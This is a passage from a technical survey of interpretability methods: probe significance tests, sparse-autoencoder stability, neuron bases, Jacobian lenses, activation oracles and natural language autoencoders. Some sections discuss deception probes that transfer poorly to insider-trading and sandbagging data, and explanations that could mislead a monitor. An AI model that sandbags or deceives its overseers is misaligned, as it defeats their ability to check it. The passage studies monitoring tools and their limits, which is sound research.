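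*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends simple probes with control baselines and treats a successful probe mainly as a source of hypotheses to test causally.

### The Monte Carlo test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns these comparisons into a significance test. A researcher builds *B* null models, which keep the network's architecture but lack the learned mechanism of interest, and runs the entire analysis on each one. The *p*-value is

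*p* = (1 + number of null scores at or above the observed score) / (*B* + 1).

If the trained network were another draw from the null models, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the *B* + 1 scores. Adding 1 includes the trained network's own score in the count, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen threshold for any *B*.

With *B* = 100, if no null model reaches the observed score, *p* = 1/101, or about 0.0099. If seven do, *p* = 8/101, or about 0.079, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. *p* stays below the threshold only if four or fewer do, since 5/101 is just under 0.05.

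The smallest possible *p*-value with *B* null models is 1/(*B* + 1), so even 20 null models can yield a significant result at the 0.05 threshold. A researcher who tests 12 layers and applies the simplest correction, dividing the threshold by 12, needs a *p*-value of at most 0.0042, which requires at least 239 null models. Alternatively, she can run a single test on the best layer's score, provided that she also uses the best layer's score for each null model.

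### Three experiments with random networks

*Dead Salmons* applies the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 null models. Two of the tasks use BERT, an early transformer from Google. In the first, the researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 film-review sentences and trained linear probes to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did about as well on BERT networks with random weights, and no layer of the trained network passed the test.

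A random network still gives each word its own vector, and the average vector over a sentence still depends on which words occur in it. A probe can therefore learn that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews, even though the network has learned nothing about films or English.

The second task was to predict the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. Only the middle layers of the trained BERT did significantly better than the random networks.

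For the third, the researchers averaged the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open language model, over the tokens of place names and predicted latitude and longitude. This time the null models kept the trained embeddings, and only the layers above them were random. The embeddings alone gave an *R*² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained final layers did significantly better than the null, by about 25 standard deviations, though the paper describes the improvement as slight. The scores of the random networks evidently vary so little that even a small gain is many standard deviations.

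Passing this test doesn't rule out an explanation from the text. In *How High Is 0.6?*, letter counts alone reached an *R*² of 0.61 for places around the world, higher than Pythia's embeddings did. The two studies used different probes and data splits, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but a claim about a world map should hold under both comparisons.

### What a failed test means

BERT does have information about the sentiment of film reviews, since the probes beat guessing on the trained network. The random networks have this information too, and the test measures whether training has made it easier to read than it is in a random network. *Dead Salmons* makes the same point about parts of speech, much of which one can read directly from the embeddings and still recover after random layers.

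A failed test doesn't show that training added nothing, either. With 1,000 sentences, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest gain, and the trained BERT's advantage did grow in the later layers. Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the embeddings were random. Probes on the first layer identified parts of speech with similar accuracy, 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for the random one, but encoding the labels took 192 kilobits with the trained model's representations and 294 with the random one's.

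### Choosing a null model

Different null models test different claims, so a *p*-value means little unless the paper says how it built them.

| Null model | Question | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Does training make the property easier to read? | A gain may come entirely from the trained embeddings |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | Do the trained layers add anything to the embeddings? | Does not show which layers matter |
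| One block of layers random | Does this block's training contribute? | Later layers receive inputs unlike any they saw in training |
| Labels shuffled | Could the probe score this well if activations and labels were unrelated? | A random network can easily pass |
| Activations rotated | Does the result depend on individual coordinates? | Cannot test an ordinary linear probe |

Shuffling the labels is the traditional test, and it catches overfitting. But the random BERT networks would probably pass it on film reviews, because the words in a review are related to its sentiment.

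Rotation is useful for claims about single neurons, but not for linear probes on the same layer. The probe can compensate for the rotation, as a later layer of the model could, without changing its predictions or the penalty on its weights. All 100 null scores would therefore tie with the observed score, so *p* = 101/101 = 1 however well the model represents the property.

The need for null models extends beyond probes, since SAEs also find seemingly interpretable features in random transformers.

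### Probes on new datasets

Testing a probe on a different dataset removes many shortcuts, because clues in the wording of one dataset seldom carry over to another. *How High Is 0.6?* gives an example from earlier work on truth probes. In two datasets of comparisons between numbers, a classifier that sees only the text can distinguish true statements from false ones with at least 97% accuracy. When the classifier is trained on those datasets and tested on statements about Spanish–English translations, its accuracy drops to 49%, which is chance level, while the probes reach 97% on the same test.

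Other transfers fail. The probes of Ying and colleagues transferred well among their five kinds of truth, although this result is slightly inflated because the team chose the layer and type of probe for that purpose. On the sycophantic answers, the same probes scored an AUROC of only about 0.55. They did equally badly on a dataset in which the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement violates the user's expectations and counts as a lie. A probe trained on that dataset scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance, as we would expect if it had partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed.

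A model may have a general representation of truth even if a probe trained on one dataset transfers poorly to others. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did well on all of them. Many directions can separate the true and false statements in a single dataset, and training on that dataset alone doesn't favor the one that works on the others. But the joint probe may only add up separate cues for separate datasets, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge. A stricter test would train the probe on all but one dataset and then evaluate it on the one left out.

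*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) takes the opposite view, that models have no universal truth signal. It reports that probes trained on different tasks mostly point in different directions, with cosines below 0.5, and that only probes with similar directions transfer to each other's tasks. Ying and colleagues reply that the ordinary cosine is misleading here. Their activations vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, and two probes can differ greatly along the remaining ones and still classify every statement alike. They therefore weight the cosine by Σ, the covariance of the test data:

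*w*ₐᵀΣ*w*ᵦ / √(*w*ₐᵀΣ*w*ₐ · *w*ᵦᵀΣ*w*ᵦ).

This version accounts for 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The improvement is not surprising, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is nearly perfect on that data, another whose scores correlate with it must do well too. The formula also requires a probe trained on the new dataset, so it can't predict transfer to an unlabelled dataset.

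Probes often transfer weakly to data unlike their training data. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) lists several other studies that found this, including one in which paraphrases and typos affected the results. Weak transfer is a particular problem for safety monitoring, where the deception that matters may look unlike anything in the training data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations during deceptive role-play. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.606 on one about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Probes trained on the new datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations contained the relevant information.

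Yoo and Skapars then restricted the role-play probe to a few of the main directions along which the role-play activations vary. With the best 8 to 15 directions, the probe transferred almost as well as probes trained on the new data, but they needed labels from the new data to find those directions. When they instead had a language model pick directions whose descriptions sounded general, the score on the harder insider-trading dataset rose from 0.706 to 0.881, but the score on sandbagging only from 0.606 to 0.662.

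## Estimating features without labels

A probe can only look for a property that someone has already thought of and labelled, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of directions from a large collection of activations, so that adding a few of the directions together approximates any given activation. Researchers then interpret each direction by looking at the text that activates it. Many directions seem to have a clear meaning. For example, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports one direction in GPT-2 for reflexive pronouns and another for words about peace and calm. But repeating the procedure on the same activations can produce a partly different dictionary, so it is hard to argue that either dictionary lists the features the model uses.

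### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation *h* and computes one number for each feature:

*z* = σ(*Eh* + *b*).

The function σ turns negative numbers into zero and, in some designs, small positive ones too. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*.

Each column of *D* is a direction, and the matching entry of *z* is the amount of that direction in the reconstruction. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, *h* has 768 entries and the dictionary has 16,384 features, of which at most 64 are active at a time.

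In the original design, training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the activations of the features:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + α(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …).

A larger α means fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) explains a loophole in the formula. If the encoder's output halves and the decoder's directions double in length, the reconstruction stays the same but the penalty halves. Researchers therefore fix the length of each direction at 1, or multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction. A TopK SAE needs no penalty, because it keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

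The features come out of training as numbered directions without names. Researchers usually have a language model read passages in which a feature is active and write a short description of the feature. A model given only the description then predicts whether the feature is active in other passages. The share of correct predictions is the feature's detection score.

### From a dictionary to the model's own features

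A low reconstruction error shows that one can write the activations, approximately, as sparse sums of the dictionary's directions. The claim that the model itself works with these directions needs further assumptions:

- The model builds its activations by adding directions, each in a non-negative amount.
- Only a few of those directions are active at once, roughly as many as the sparsity setting allows.
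- The dictionary has about the right number of entries.
- Only one dictionary fits the activations this well, and training finds it.
- Whatever the reconstruction misses doesn't matter to the claim.

The SAEs in the main experiment account for 89% of the variance in the activations, but they may still miss low-variance directions that later layers rely on, because squared error gives most weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot.

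Retraining with another random seed tests the fourth assumption. If only one dictionary fits and training finds it, both seeds should produce the same dictionary.

### The same SAE, trained 96 times

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with a different seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some feature in that run. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Over a third of the features fell between these two groups, although the paper describes that range as thinly populated.

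In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found much less agreement. They trained SAEs with 131,000 features on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The two figures don't conflict, because both the model and the dictionary were much larger than in the GPT-2 experiment, but neither figure is a general rate for SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

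In GPT-2, features that fail to reappear (unstable features) also matter less. They are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far less. Among features with good detection scores, the word "substring" appears in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% of the unstable group and 32% of the stable group. A description like "words starting with El" is therefore some reason to question whether a second run would find the feature.

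As the team increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. Estimation error would have kept shrinking with more data, so the plateau suggests that several dictionaries fit about equally well, or that training settles into different solutions depending on where it starts.

Gerasimov and colleagues favour the first explanation. Individual unstable features rarely reappear in other runs, but together they span a region of the activation space that other runs reproduce accurately. This region has an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, or 59% to 65% of the full 768, which is smaller than that of the region stable features span. To check that a shared region can cause instability, the team built artificial data from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, 80 of them generic and 20 lying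 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a shared region can produce unstable features, though not that it produces all of those in GPT-2.

The experiment tests only one source of disagreement, the starting weights. All 96 runs used the same text in the same order, so the 75% doesn't measure how many features would still appear if the text changed.

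### An example in a plane

Two dictionaries can have no features in common and still describe the same activations. Suppose the activations are points in a plane, spread evenly in all directions around the origin. The first dictionary has directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and the second has directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Ignoring the encoder, suppose each dictionary represents a point with whatever non-negative combination of its directions works best.

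Every point lies between two neighbouring directions of each dictionary, so both dictionaries can rebuild it exactly with at most two active features. For example, the point one unit from the origin at 90 degrees is 0.58 times dictionary one's direction at 0 degrees plus 1.15 times its direction at 120 degrees. In dictionary two, the same point is 1.15 times the direction at 60 degrees plus 0.58 times the direction at 180 degrees. The coefficients add up to 1.73 in both cases. Other points have a lower total in one dictionary than in the other, but the totals over the whole cloud are equal, so the sparsity penalty does not favour either dictionary.

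Each direction in dictionary one is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in dictionary two. The cosine is 0.5, below the threshold of 0.7, so no feature reappears.

If both dictionaries instead have four directions, 90 degrees apart, and the second is rotated by 45 degrees, the two are again as far apart as they can be. But the nearest cosine is now 0.707, so every feature reappears at a threshold of 0.7, while none would at 0.71. With four directions, a feature has a match at 0.7 whatever the rotation, even though the directions are arbitrary. With three directions and a random rotation, it has one about 76% of the time.

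A cosine of 0.7 is much harder to reach by chance in 768 dimensions. A random direction would rarely have a cosine above 0.2 with any of 16,384 others, so the stable features in GPT-2 are not chance matches between random directions. But where many features crowd into a few dimensions, a match can be easy to get, and a failure to match can mean only that the second run rotated the same set. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold and found that a stricter one lowers the stable share and raises the unstable share for every type of SAE. They note that the exact sizes of the two groups depend on the cutoffs. A paper that reports stability should give results for several thresholds and compare the regions that the features span as well as the individual features.

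If the points were bunched at 60, 180 and 300 degrees, dictionary two would be sparser. For a point at one of those angles, it would need one feature in the amount 1, while dictionary one would need two features with a total of 2. Sparsity can therefore single out a dictionary only if the data have the right structure.

### How sparsity and size change the dictionary

The type of sparse autoencoder (SAE) and its sparsity setting affect both how well it fits and how repeatable its features are. These results from Gerasimov and colleagues are for SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets activations below that threshold to zero.

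| Type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Letting a TopK SAE use more features at once improves the fit but makes the features less repeatable, probably because there are more ways to divide up the same activation. The older ReLU design fits worst but is very stable, and Paulo and Belrose also found it more stable than TopK. Fit doesn't determine stability, though. The SAEs in the last two rows explain the same share of the variance, but one has three times as many unstable features as the other, a difference that someone choosing by reconstruction score alone would miss.

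The size of an SAE's dictionary changes which features it finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any dictionary size gives a complete list of features that don't divide further. They moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching. Some of these features were missing from the smaller SAE, so its list was incomplete.

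A larger dictionary contains features that a smaller one lacks, but also compounds of features the smaller one already has. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs on the decoder directions of other SAEs, treating each direction as if it were an activation, and found that features often broke down into combinations of features from a smaller SAE. If a large dictionary has an entry for Italian opera, for example, that entry may be little more than the sum of a small dictionary's entries for Italy and for opera. The question of whether the model has a feature for Italian opera can therefore be answered only for a given dictionary size. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size to suit the task, or looking for the model's basic units by other means.

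### SAEs on random networks

Good descriptions don't show that a feature comes from anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and still got features with plausible automatic descriptions. The reason is probably the same as for the film-review probes in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. A feature can respond reliably to the vector for "peace" even if the network has learned nothing about peace.

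Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison with a randomized copy of GPT-2. Many features again had high detection scores, but hardly any were stable across seeds over a wide range of thresholds, whereas the trained GPT-2 had a large group of stable features. Measuring stability therefore revealed a failure here that was not apparent from the descriptions, so it makes sense to report both scores for a trained model and its randomized copy. Neither score shows whether the model uses a feature.

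### When recovery is provable

Mathematicians have long known that one can sometimes reconstruct a long list of numbers from a much shorter one, provided that most entries in the long list are zero. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, apply this result, known as compressed sensing, to neural networks. They suppose that each input has *n* hidden variables, collected in a vector *z*, and that a network learns to predict a label that depends on them. Their theorem shows that one can recover *z* exactly from the network's representation under these conditions:

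1. The input fully determines the hidden variables, through a continuous and invertible function.
2. The score of each label, before the scores become probabilities, is a linear function of *z*.
3. The representation has at least as many dimensions as the number of independent combinations of *z* on which the labels depend.
4. Training reaches the best possible solution.
5. At most *k* of the hidden variables are non-zero for any input.
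6. The matrix *A** that compresses *z* into those combinations sends no vector with 2*k* or fewer non-zero entries to zero, except the zero vector.

Under the first four conditions, the part of the representation that affects the output equals *Az* for some matrix *A* that sends exactly the same vectors to zero as *A**. Suppose two candidates, *z* and *z*′, each have at most *k* non-zero entries and *Az* = *Az*′. Then *A*(*z* − *z*′) = 0. The difference has at most 2*k* non-zero entries, so by the last condition it must be zero, and the candidates are the same.

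The plane example violates the last condition. Directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees add up to zero, and with *k* = 2 the condition rules out any such cancellation among four or fewer directions. In a plane, any three directions have some combination that cancels, so recovery works only if a single feature is active at a time. A model with 768 dimensions has room for far more features to be active at once, but a few features that share a plane are enough to break the condition. The 20 directions in the artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues broke it this way, and those were the ones their SAEs failed to recover. The seven days of the week would also break it if a model placed them on a circle and each had its own feature.

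The theorem also assumes that *A* is known when it shows that *z* is unique. An SAE has to learn the equivalent of *A* from the activations alone, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will recover *z*. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, a method trained on the true values of *z* recovered them almost perfectly. Dictionary learning, which had only the activations, reached a correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when one was active at a time, and did much worse as more became active.

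Real language models probably don't meet all six conditions. Training isn't guaranteed to reach the best solution. The theorem applies to the representation that the network maps linearly to its output, which in a transformer is the last one, but researchers often train SAEs on middle layers. The third condition is also doubtful. If the next token in ordinary text depends on more independent combinations of variables than the residual stream has dimensions, then by a second theorem in the paper, the best representation is generally not linear in the hidden variables. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, 768 dimensions, or even 2,880, may not be enough.

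Nobody can check the sparsity condition directly, because that would require knowing the hidden variables. Zhou and Klindt regard the existence of true sparse variables as the largest gap between their theory and real data, and suggest that no amount of data may settle whether they exist. They therefore looked for indirect evidence. If separate systems recover the same variables, the most interpretable neurons in one system should have counterparts in the others. This held for all twelve pairings of four vision models, and more weakly among three small language models. In recordings from two macaques, the correlations were positive but not statistically significant, at 0.16 and 0.14. Networks trained on similar data might develop similar neurons for other reasons, so the results are compatible with the theory but provide only weak support for it.

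### More stable dictionaries

Researchers have tried to make separately trained SAEs learn the same features by constraining the training. Each feature has two directions, the encoder row *e* that detects it and the decoder column *d* that writes it. Brzozowski and Chung observe that standard training does not fix the relation between these directions. In the simplest case, where one feature reconstructs an activation *x* perfectly, *x* = (*e*·*x*)*d*, so *x* is a multiple of *d* and *e*·*d* = 1. In standard SAEs, *e*·*d* is near 1 for many features but near 0 for a sizeable group, and the features in that group tend not to appear in a second SAE.

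Their method, aligned training, forces the value to be 1 for every feature. It trains a free vector *a* in place of the encoder row and computes

*e* = *a* + ((1 − *a*·*d*) / ‖*d*‖²)*d*.

Taking the product with *d* confirms that *e*·*d* = 1 for any *a*. On Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, this constraint made the dictionaries of two runs more similar throughout training. It also nearly eliminated dead features, which never become active on any input and make up about 20% of a standard ReLU SAE with 4,096 features. Brzozowski and Chung tested only two small models. The constraint doesn't distinguish between the two dictionaries in a case like the plane, because both can satisfy it.

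Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 features that had reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. Its average detection score was slightly higher (0.85 against 0.82), but its scores on two tests of how cleanly it separates concepts were slightly lower. The further training made some of the chosen features less stable, which suggests that the unstable directions are somewhat useful for reconstruction.

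Agreement between runs is informative only if the runs could have disagreed. Archetypal SAEs, another proposal for stable dictionaries, tie each feature to typical examples from the data. Brzozowski and Chung report that these SAEs appeared stable because every run started at the same points. Pooling has a milder form of this problem, since it selects features that reappear. If all the SAEs share a wrong assumption, such as a sparsity setting far from the model's own sparsity, the features produced by that assumption will also reappear.

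### Single neurons as units

Researchers may not need a learned dictionary. A feed-forward layer applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons, unlike rotating the residual stream, changes what the layer computes. Two researchers who examine neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of the same model are therefore studying the same object, whatever seed they use. Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

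In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, who had helped to find such examples, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread them. He attributed much of the confusion to flaws in InceptionV1's design and to weak tools. With later improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. He explained most of the remaining cases as growth during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". Because the last phrase doesn't contain "iy", the neuron's inputs look unrelated to someone who sees only the end result.

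Cammarata also gives preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He warns that the figures depend on how far one looks into weak activations and what counts as one thing. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the field can so far explain less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the leading models.

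Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They found that ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model distinguished passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy for the same reason that detection scores are high on random networks. In a harder test, the judge simulated the neuron token by token where it was strongly active, and the simulated values undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

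Neurons look even more consistent when judged by what they write to the residual stream instead of what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on prompts about password cracking and about the Gospels. It adds "John" in both cases, for the tool John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Whether "John" counts as one concept or two again depends on how one defines a concept.

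This work weakens the argument that nothing simpler than SAEs would do. It also contradicts the claim that SAEs give a sparser description, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. But descriptions of individual neurons don't fully account for the residual stream. Attention also adds to the stream, many neurons write to it at once, and a later layer may respond to the sum of their outputs. To establish what an activation in the stream represents, such as the user's native language, a researcher still has to find a direction.

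In practice, the choice of detection method may depend mainly on whether labels exist. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to flag harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

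## Turning activations into words

The features of an SAE come without names, so researchers have to work out what each one stands for. Verbal readouts skip this step and turn an activation directly into words, either a ranked list of tokens or a passage of English. The output is easy to read, but a fluent sentence about an activation can be false, or it can be a correct guess based on the surrounding text or general knowledge.

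### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The simplest verbal readout is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed in 2020. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so one can treat an activation *h* from a middle layer as if it came from the last layer and compute

softmax(*W* norm(*h*)).

Here *W* is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's final normalisation step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The most probable tokens are the readout. The method needs no training, but it assumes that a direction has the same meaning in every layer. This is roughly true near the end of the model but often false earlier.

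In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a correction called the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change to an activation would alter what the model writes, at that point or later in the text. Let *h*(*t*) be the activation at the chosen layer and position *t*, and *f*(*t*′) the last layer's activation at position *t*′. The matrix ∂*f*(*t*′)/∂*h*(*t*), called the Jacobian, describes how a small change in the first shifts the second. The lens averages it over a thousand prompts, all positions *t* and all positions *t*′ from *t* onwards:

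*J* = E[∂*f*(*t*′)/∂*h*(*t*)].

The readout is then

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*)).

If *J* is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The average is meant to separate a general tendency to mention a concept from the use of that concept in a particular prompt.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while working out 3² − 2 without writing it down. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top tokens changed from "arithmetic" and "math" in early layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones, and to the rest of the word in the last layers. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the tuned lens, an older method that trains a linear map for each layer to match the model's final predictions, tends to skip such intermediate steps and go straight to the output. They also argue that the representations the newer lens finds work like a shared workspace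 for the model's reasoning, a larger claim that needs its own evidence.

### What the J-space depends on

Each row of *WJ* is a direction tied to one token, called a J-lens vector. To list the concepts in an activation, Gurnee and colleagues approximate it as a sum of at most *k* of these vectors, each in a non-negative amount:

*h* ≈ *c*₁*v*₁ + … + *c*ₖ*v*ₖ.

The J-space is the set of all points that one can write exactly in this form. At every layer, the J-space point nearest to an activation accounted for at most 10% of the variance, so most of what the activations contain lies outside the J-space.

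This resembles the decomposition of an SAE, except that the dictionary comes from the model's own weights and vocabulary and doesn't depend on a random seed. The dictionary still has more vectors than the residual stream has dimensions, so an activation has many decompositions. Suppose the vectors for "orange" and "lemon" are perpendicular, "citrus" lies halfway between them, and all three have length 1. An activation made of 1 unit of "orange" and 0.8 of "lemon" can also be written as 0.2 of "orange" plus 1.13 of "citrus". If *k* is 1, "citrus" accounts for about 99% of the squared length. Whether "lemon" appears on the list therefore depends on *k* and on the search algorithm.

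Gurnee and colleagues call the choice of *k* "somewhat arbitrary" and vary it within the paper, usually at 25 or below. They say the decomposition typically gives a different and less repetitive set of concepts than the ranked list. Their main findings held under several changes to how they computed the average, such as using a different number of prompts or counting only effects on the current token.

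A concept's absence from the readout is weak evidence that the model lacks it. The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. Averaging also favours some directions over others. If a direction promotes a word in half of all contexts and suppresses it in the other half, its effects nearly cancel out in the average. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) derives a preference of this kind, in which the lens mainly picks up "coherent" directions, roughly those along which a small change grows strongly and consistently through the later layers.

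The meaning of "J-space" varies between papers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses the term for the geometry of the J-lens vectors, while *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses it for the range of layers where the lens works best.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "What language is this text in?" In the design from *Activation Oracles* (2025), the oracle is a lightly retrained copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains the question and some placeholder tokens. After the second layer, software adds the activation *h* to the oracle's own activation *r* at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

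*r* + ‖*r*‖ *h*/‖*h*‖.

The oracle trains on questions with known answers. Some ask about instructions that only the other model saw, some ask for a yes-or-no classification, and some ask for the tokens just before or after the activation.

A question put to an oracle can suggest its own answer. For example, asking whether the model takes the user for a Russian speaker already supplies a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that simple rewordings moved the oracles' scores by up to 10 points in either direction. One pair of wordings was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The oracles also confidently made things up, although the team thinks its narrow training data made both problems worse.

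Training on nearby tokens lets the oracle use a shortcut that *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls text inversion, which is to infer the text near the activation and paraphrase it. On three tasks where this could not help, the publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models performed at or barely above chance. When asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written it, the oracle produced the same few numbers whatever the problem was. It did better on tasks closer to its training, and could detect a subtle artificial change to the activations before the change affected the text.

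An oracle's answer doesn't indicate how reliable it is. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways to estimate confidence, using models trained to keep a secret word. The best was to list the possible words and have the oracle score each one, which also made all four oracles tested more accurate. This only works if the right answer is on the list. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) stresses that an activation can contain a concept that the oracle cannot put into words, so an oracle's "no" is still weak evidence that the concept is absent.

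### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in May 2026 and used them in the Russian case. NLAs need neither a question nor a labelled answer. Both networks in an NLA start as copies of the model under study.

1. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with the rescaled activation *h* in place of one token's embedding. It then writes an explanation *z*, usually a few short paragraphs.
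2. The reconstructor sees only the explanation. It consists of the model's layers up to the one that *h* came from, plus a learned linear map (with an added constant) that turns its final activation into a reconstruction *R*(*z*).
3. Both networks need a warm start, because a verbaliser that has never seen an activation in place of a word writes nonsense. The team cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which features of the text a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary.
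4. Reinforcement learning follows. The verbaliser writes explanations for each activation and receives a reward based on −‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖², so explanations that lead to a better reconstruction become more likely. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains on the new explanations by ordinary regression.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

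FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start typically brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. They therefore still missed 20% to 40% of the variance. Training also scales all activations to length 1, so the score ignores their magnitude.

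### Why good reconstruction doesn't make the sentences true

The reward never compares an explanation with the facts. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can make up for this. Let π be a relabelling of texts that swaps, for example, "Russian" and "Korean" wherever they occur. If the verbaliser writes π(*z*) instead of *z*, and a new reconstructor *R*′ first undoes the swap, then

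*R*′(π(*z*)) = *R*(*z*).

Every reconstruction is unchanged, but a person reading the explanations now thinks the user is Korean. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to pick out an activation while describing it wrongly. Similarly, a library shelf mark picks out a book without describing its contents.

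The warm start makes a wholesale swap unlikely because it begins with ordinary English. But the explanations' plausibility then comes partly from that starting point rather than from the reward. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which an NLA that started from implausible claims reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard one, though judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

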